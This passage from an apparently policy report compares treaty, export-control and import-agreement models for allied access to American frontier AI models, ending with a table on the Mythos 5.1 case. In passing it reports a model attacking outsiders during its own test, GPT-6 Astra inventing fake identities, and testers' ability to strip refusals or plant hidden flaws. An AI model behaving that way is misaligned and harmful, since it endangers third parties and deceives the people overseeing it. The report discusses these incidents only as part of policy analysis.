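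American civil nuclear agreements are a closer match on ownership, because private companies sell much of the equipment. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires an agreement with the buyer's government before American firms may export reactors, their critical parts or their fuel. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) counts more than 20 such agreements with individual countries, plus others with the European nuclear community and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Specific Licenses* calls them a "legally binding framework".

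The law sets nine conditions for an agreement with a country that has no nuclear weapons. Among other things, the partner must guard what it receives, not use it for any military purpose, and get American consent before passing it on. The United States can demand the equipment back if the partner explodes a nuclear device or ends its inspection agreement with the IAEA. This last condition would not apply to Britain, because the U.S. Code exempts agreements with nuclear-weapon states from it.

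These agreements deal with security, onward sharing and withdrawal better than anything written about AI. A partner can read in advance what would make it lose the equipment, whereas users of Fable 5 in June could not read in advance what would make them lose access. However, Kerr and Nikitin stress that an agreement authorises cooperation but does not guarantee it, and that each export still needs its own licence or other authorisation. Congress also has 90 days of continuous session to review a new agreement, which would be reasonable for a framework covering many future models but far too long for a single model.

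Copying section 123 carries a less obvious danger. In June, lawyers doubted that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. An ally that signed an agreement to regulate such use as an "export" would help settle the question in Washington's favour.

AUKUS, the defence pact that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in 2021, led to exemptions from export licensing. In 2024 the US Commerce Department dropped most of its licence requirements for Australia and Britain. The State Department then let approved companies and agencies in all three countries trade most defence items without a licence, apart from a list of excluded technologies. Australia and Britain first had to satisfy the United States that their export controls were comparable to its own.

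For AI, the useful part is the approved-user list, which could name AISI or a British power company and exempt it in advance. But the exemptions rest on American regulations, which Washington can amend alone, and they didn't protect Britain from a new control. Lutnick's June letter required a licence for every destination, whatever its standing under AUKUS. A new administration had already ended the AI Diffusion Rule's exemptions for allies by abandoning the rule. An exemption also only permits a company to share a model, so Anthropic could still choose to keep its model in the United States.

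### Proposals from research institutes, companies and Brussels

Hurel and colleagues have done the most detailed work on security conditions. Their access–risk matrix covers seven kinds of access, from sending the model questions to working on the developer's own hardware, and rates each one low, medium or high for every risk that applies, such as theft of the model. They rate sending questions high for helping someone break the safeguards and medium for theft by distillation. They rate permission to alter the model's internals high for several risks, because a tester could remove the model's refusals or plant a hidden flaw that affects later users.

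To address these risks, they recommend that passwords and keys expire automatically, that testers pass a security assessment before they start, and that testers report dangerous abilities to the developer within an agreed number of hours. These precautions matter because models can leak. In February 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without restricting access to the underlying files, and the full model ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

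A developer and a testing institute could copy much of this into a contract. That would give them the fourth item on the list almost ready-made, and shared definitions of access would help with the second. The ratings are expert judgments, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. The framework also leaves out access by government regulators, so the EU AI Office can't use it to decide what to ask for.

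Its risk categories concern people who steal or misuse a model, and mistakes that expose it. None centres on a model that attacks outsiders during its own test, a gap that became visible within months, when this happened at AISI in July. The matrix would do little to reassure a developer nervous about AISI after that incident. A more fundamental problem is that shared standards can't help much when the obstacle is a White House that wants American testers to go first.

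The German Marshall Fund, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, addresses that political obstacle in *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The paper proposes a working group in which the United States and Europe would resolve disputes over AI export controls before they do more damage. The group would be based on an agreement to recognise each other's cybersecurity rules, which the two sides have promised to pursue as part of their trade framework.

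The argument for expecting Washington to listen is that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea provide important parts of the AI supply chain, including the machines that print the most advanced chips. The German Marshall Fund concludes that no American system for controlling frontier AI can work without them. It considers the existing international export-control groups too slow, because they have many members and decide by consensus.

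The two sides have said only that they will pursue a recognition agreement, so the working group would not yet have an agreement to build on. Such a forum also would not have helped much in June, when officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take its models down. It could resolve a dispute like that only if the United States promised to consult before acting, which is the seventh item on the list and the hardest to obtain. Britain would need its own seat because it is outside the EU.

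The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have proposed something more ambitious. At the G7 summit, they jointly called for an American-led coalition with binding rules, according to the German Marshall Fund. The rules would cover structured access to advanced models, chip controls that exclude adversaries, and cooperation on risks such as bioterrorism. The companies' support is valuable because they own the models, though they would also benefit commercially if the coalition kept chips from their Chinese rivals. The difficulty for allies is that Washington, as leader, would probably have the final say on who counted as a member in good standing.

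The European Commission published its Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence in July. According to the German Marshall Fund's summary, the plan aims to strengthen Europe's ability to evaluate models and to create structured mechanisms for secure access to advanced systems. This preparation is sensible, because ENISA lost its chance to join Glasswing in June while it was still discussing the conditions, and a standard set of security terms might have shortened those talks. But the EU controls only its own side of an agreement, so it could decide how ENISA would guard Mythos and still not get access to the model.

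### Importing AI on negotiated terms

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI strategy for middle powers, thinks most governments are pursuing the wrong kind of independence. By middle powers he means countries with substantial economies but no realistic prospect of building a frontier model. He begins with the competitive disadvantages of weaker AI. Companies may lose business to rivals with better systems, governments may struggle to process large numbers of AI-written filings and legal challenges, and defenders are less secure when their attackers have better AI.

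He argues that these countries can't close the gap by building their own models, because the United States and China are far ahead in money, energy and chips, and the data centres now under construction will widen their lead. He therefore thinks they should import the best models under national agreements. He has little faith in ordinary subscriptions and API accounts, because young companies change the terms as they please.

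He prefers a "compute for access" bargain. A country helps to provide data centres, and in return a developer guarantees certain capabilities to that country's government and sets conditions on which the country's businesses can buy the rest. OpenAI's agreements with individual countries already do some of this on a smaller scale.

Leicht distinguishes three risks that such agreements should address. A supplier might raise its prices or offer a weaker product, which a country can guard against by making it easy to switch suppliers. It might ration access when computing power runs short, much as oil exporters restrict supply, so the country should buy from providers in several places. Finally, it might cut the country off. To prepare for this, he recommends secure domestic systems for national security work and a second-best developer in a dependable allied country as a fallback.

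This proposal covers more of the list than any other, including use, price and what the ally gives in return. It covers testing in less detail, so a government would have to add a clause for its institute.

Its main weakness is the risk of a cut-off, which Leicht admits nobody can avoid entirely. He calls a cut-off a nuclear option that would wreck the exporting country's credibility. In June, Washington cut off foreign users of two models in a single afternoon, and within days allied leaders were asking to regain access. The damage to American credibility was evidently smaller than he supposes, at least for a ban of less than three weeks. Local data centres would not have helped. Even if Anthropic had been running Fable 5 on machines in Kent, the order would have barred it from serving British customers.

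Leicht's best example is the US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal, which he says came close to the right design. He regrets that it stalled. But it stalled because Washington wanted trade concessions, so it also shows how a supplier can exploit a customer. Leicht recognises this problem and says middle powers must build up bargaining power before they sign.

A Dutch threat to withhold chip-making machines, a Japanese threat to withhold materials and a joint European order for computing power would carry more weight in a single offer than separately. Countries could also share the cost of a fallback developer. Leicht suggests that Mistral might survive in that role if several European allies relied on it.

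But each member would be tempted to settle separately. Japan got its banks into Glasswing by asking the US Treasury on its own, and might have waited longer if it had negotiated jointly with the EU. Threats over chip equipment would also hurt the companies that make it. Such threats work slowly, while most of the access disputes of 2026 lasted days or weeks. Joint bargaining is better suited to winning general terms in advance than to getting one model released.

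### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Allied governments have signed agreements with Washington about AI supply chains. Pax Silica, a State Department initiative, covers minerals, energy, chips, advanced manufacturing and data centres. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and there were 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026) by ITIF, a Washington technology think tank.

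The founding declaration of Pax Silica, in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, opens by referring to alliances that "promote the adoption of trusted technology", which is a promise to sell technology rather than share it. Evertiq's *US launches Pax Silica initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026) quotes Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg as saying at the launch that partners would build the AI ecosystem "from energy and critical minerals to high-end manufacturing and models". An ally could have taken the word "models" as an offer to share them.

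The timing of the EU's signature shows that joining Pax Silica had little to do with access to models. The Commission joined on 25 June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), while Lutnick's order still barred every European from Fable 5. The order ended five days later for reasons unrelated to Pax Silica.

Washington has also used Pax Silica to seek commitments on AI regulation. *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (MLex, 2026) reports that 35 countries committed themselves, in a separate statement in June, to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. On the list of terms, that is a concession from the ally with no access to models in return. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports that critics call the initiative non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, though he still thinks it is the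 best-placed grouping of its kind.

Ten members, but not the EU, went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to VOA (2026).

The full text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), grants no access to any model. It doesn't mention testing, early release, partner lists or notice before withdrawal. The closest it comes to granting access is a phrase in the preamble recognising the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", which creates no duty and names no technology.

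The body of the declaration defines the critical infrastructure and sensitive technologies that the signatories agree to protect. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy and communications networks. Sensitive technologies include software and knowledge that are essential to AI supply chains and would give hostile actors a serious advantage if stolen or illicitly transferred. Frontier model weights could well fit that description. If so, the declaration gives Washington a better argument for restricting a model than it gives an ally for obtaining one, especially as the preamble also calls for protecting such technologies from "undue access".

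An ally could still use the text to support its case. The preamble favours "reducing excessive dependencies" and building trusted capabilities in all the participating countries, and reliance on three American developers is surely an excessive dependency. The signatories also resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department proposed five, including one on AI security and resilience. Britain could raise pre-release testing in that group. The UAE could raise its request for a say in how the controls work, which its assistant foreign minister made in July. He attended the signing, according to The National.

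The Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* says the real test will be whether partners get better access to chips, minerals and energy infrastructure. That is a fair standard for a supply-chain agreement, but it doesn't cover access to AI models. Model testing was on Washington's diplomatic agenda that same week. According to a Reuters report relayed by VOA, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that American and Chinese officials would discuss how to share ways of testing advanced systems. Britain already has a memorandum for exchanging test methods, but the San Francisco text offers no similar arrangement to the other allies who signed it.

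### Open-weight and national models as a fallback

A government that can't secure access terms could rely on open-weight models instead. Once it has downloaded one, it can test the model for as long as it likes, use it on secret data and keep it through any dispute.

Measurements put open models about four months behind the best closed ones overall. On cyber tasks, two Chinese models were four to seven months behind. If cyber capabilities double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, that lag would make the closed models roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as capable. A defender using the weaker models would be at a noticeable but not hopeless disadvantage.

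Whether open models are worth using as a fallback depends on how long the exclusion lasts. The June ban lasted 18 days, customers outside the first group waited 13 days for GPT-5.6, and Japan joined Glasswing eight weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview. In each case, access to the American model came sooner than a comparable open model would have, assuming the usual lag. Open models become the better choice when an exclusion lasts more than about four months, or when a government fears it will be permanent.

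Open models can't give defenders the head start that makes early access to a model like Mythos valuable, because attackers can download an open model on the same day. AISI also can't learn how a closed model behaves by testing an open one. For example, a report on Kimi K3 would not have revealed that GPT-6 Astra invents fake identities.

Leicht adds that developers may stop giving models away because it is hard to earn money from them. Chinese companies may also stop publishing their best models once foreign customers depend on them, though so far they have continued. The German Marshall Fund reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, but doubts that they will match Mythos 5 soon.

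National models offer more control over future supply but cost more. Leicht thinks companies such as Mistral and Canada's Cohere can follow the frontier at a distance, but he warns governments against protecting them. A ministry that must buy the local product may end up with worse AI than its rivals, and politicians who have invested heavily in a national champion will be slow to admit that it isn't catching up. His warning applies most to countries that hope to reach the frontier, and less to a modest fallback for emergencies, which he supports.

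The German Marshall Fund expects Europe to use its own systems for national security data and American ones for commerce and industry. It points out that France's domestic intelligence agency is replacing Palantir, an American data-analysis company, with the French firm ChapsVision, and that its German counterpart has made a similar change. These are steps towards independence, but software that searches and links records is much easier to replace than a frontier model.

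### What each would have changed for Mythos 5.1

Mythos 5.1 is a useful test because nobody outside the two companies and the White House knows why AISI did not get access to it. Anthropic may have left AISI out of the 1 September launch at the White House's request, or it may have decided alone. The table covers both possibilities and assumes that the arrangement was already in force.

| Arrangement | If the White House had asked | If Anthropic had decided alone |
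|---|---|---|
| UKUSA-style exchange | AISI sees American test results, if contracts allow | The same |
| Treaty duty not to obstruct | Washington has to drop the request or break its word | No change |
| Section 123-style framework | Clearer grounds for refusal, but no guaranteed access | No change |
| AUKUS-style exemption | Little change, as no licence rule was involved | No change |
| Access–risk matrix | Little change | Anthropic has fewer security reasons to refuse |
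| US–EU working group | A place for the EU to object | No change |
| EU action plan | The EU is better prepared, but has no model | The same |
| Leicht's import agreement, with a testing clause | Anthropic has a contractual reason to refuse | Anthropic owes AISI the model |
| Joint middle-power bargaining | Depends on terms won beforehand | Depends on terms won beforehand |
| Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration | No change | No change |
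| Open-weight fallback | A comparable model in about January to April 2027 | The same |

The import agreement does best because it binds the owner of the model. It would have mattered even if the White House had asked, because the September request apparently had no legal force and Anthropic could have told officials that it had a contract to honour. Anthropic might still have preferred to upset London rather than Washington, given what the Commerce Department had done to it in June. If officials had replied with a formal export order, the contract would have had little effect.

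Britain would therefore have needed a second promise, from Washington, not to interfere with AISI's arrangements with developers. A short promise might let AISI test every model that CAISI receives, at the same time as CAISI, under agreed security rules. AISI would send its results to both the developer and the American testers, and hold back details that could help an attacker. Except in an emergency, Washington could interrupt the work only by giving written reasons and a fixed period of notice. In return, Washington would get a second set of tests. AISI's testing found troubling behaviour in GPT-6 Astra that same month.

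None of this would have let a British hospital or power company use Mythos 5.1. Such an organisation would have needed use access, which required a place on Anthropic's partner list and the US government's agreement to that place.
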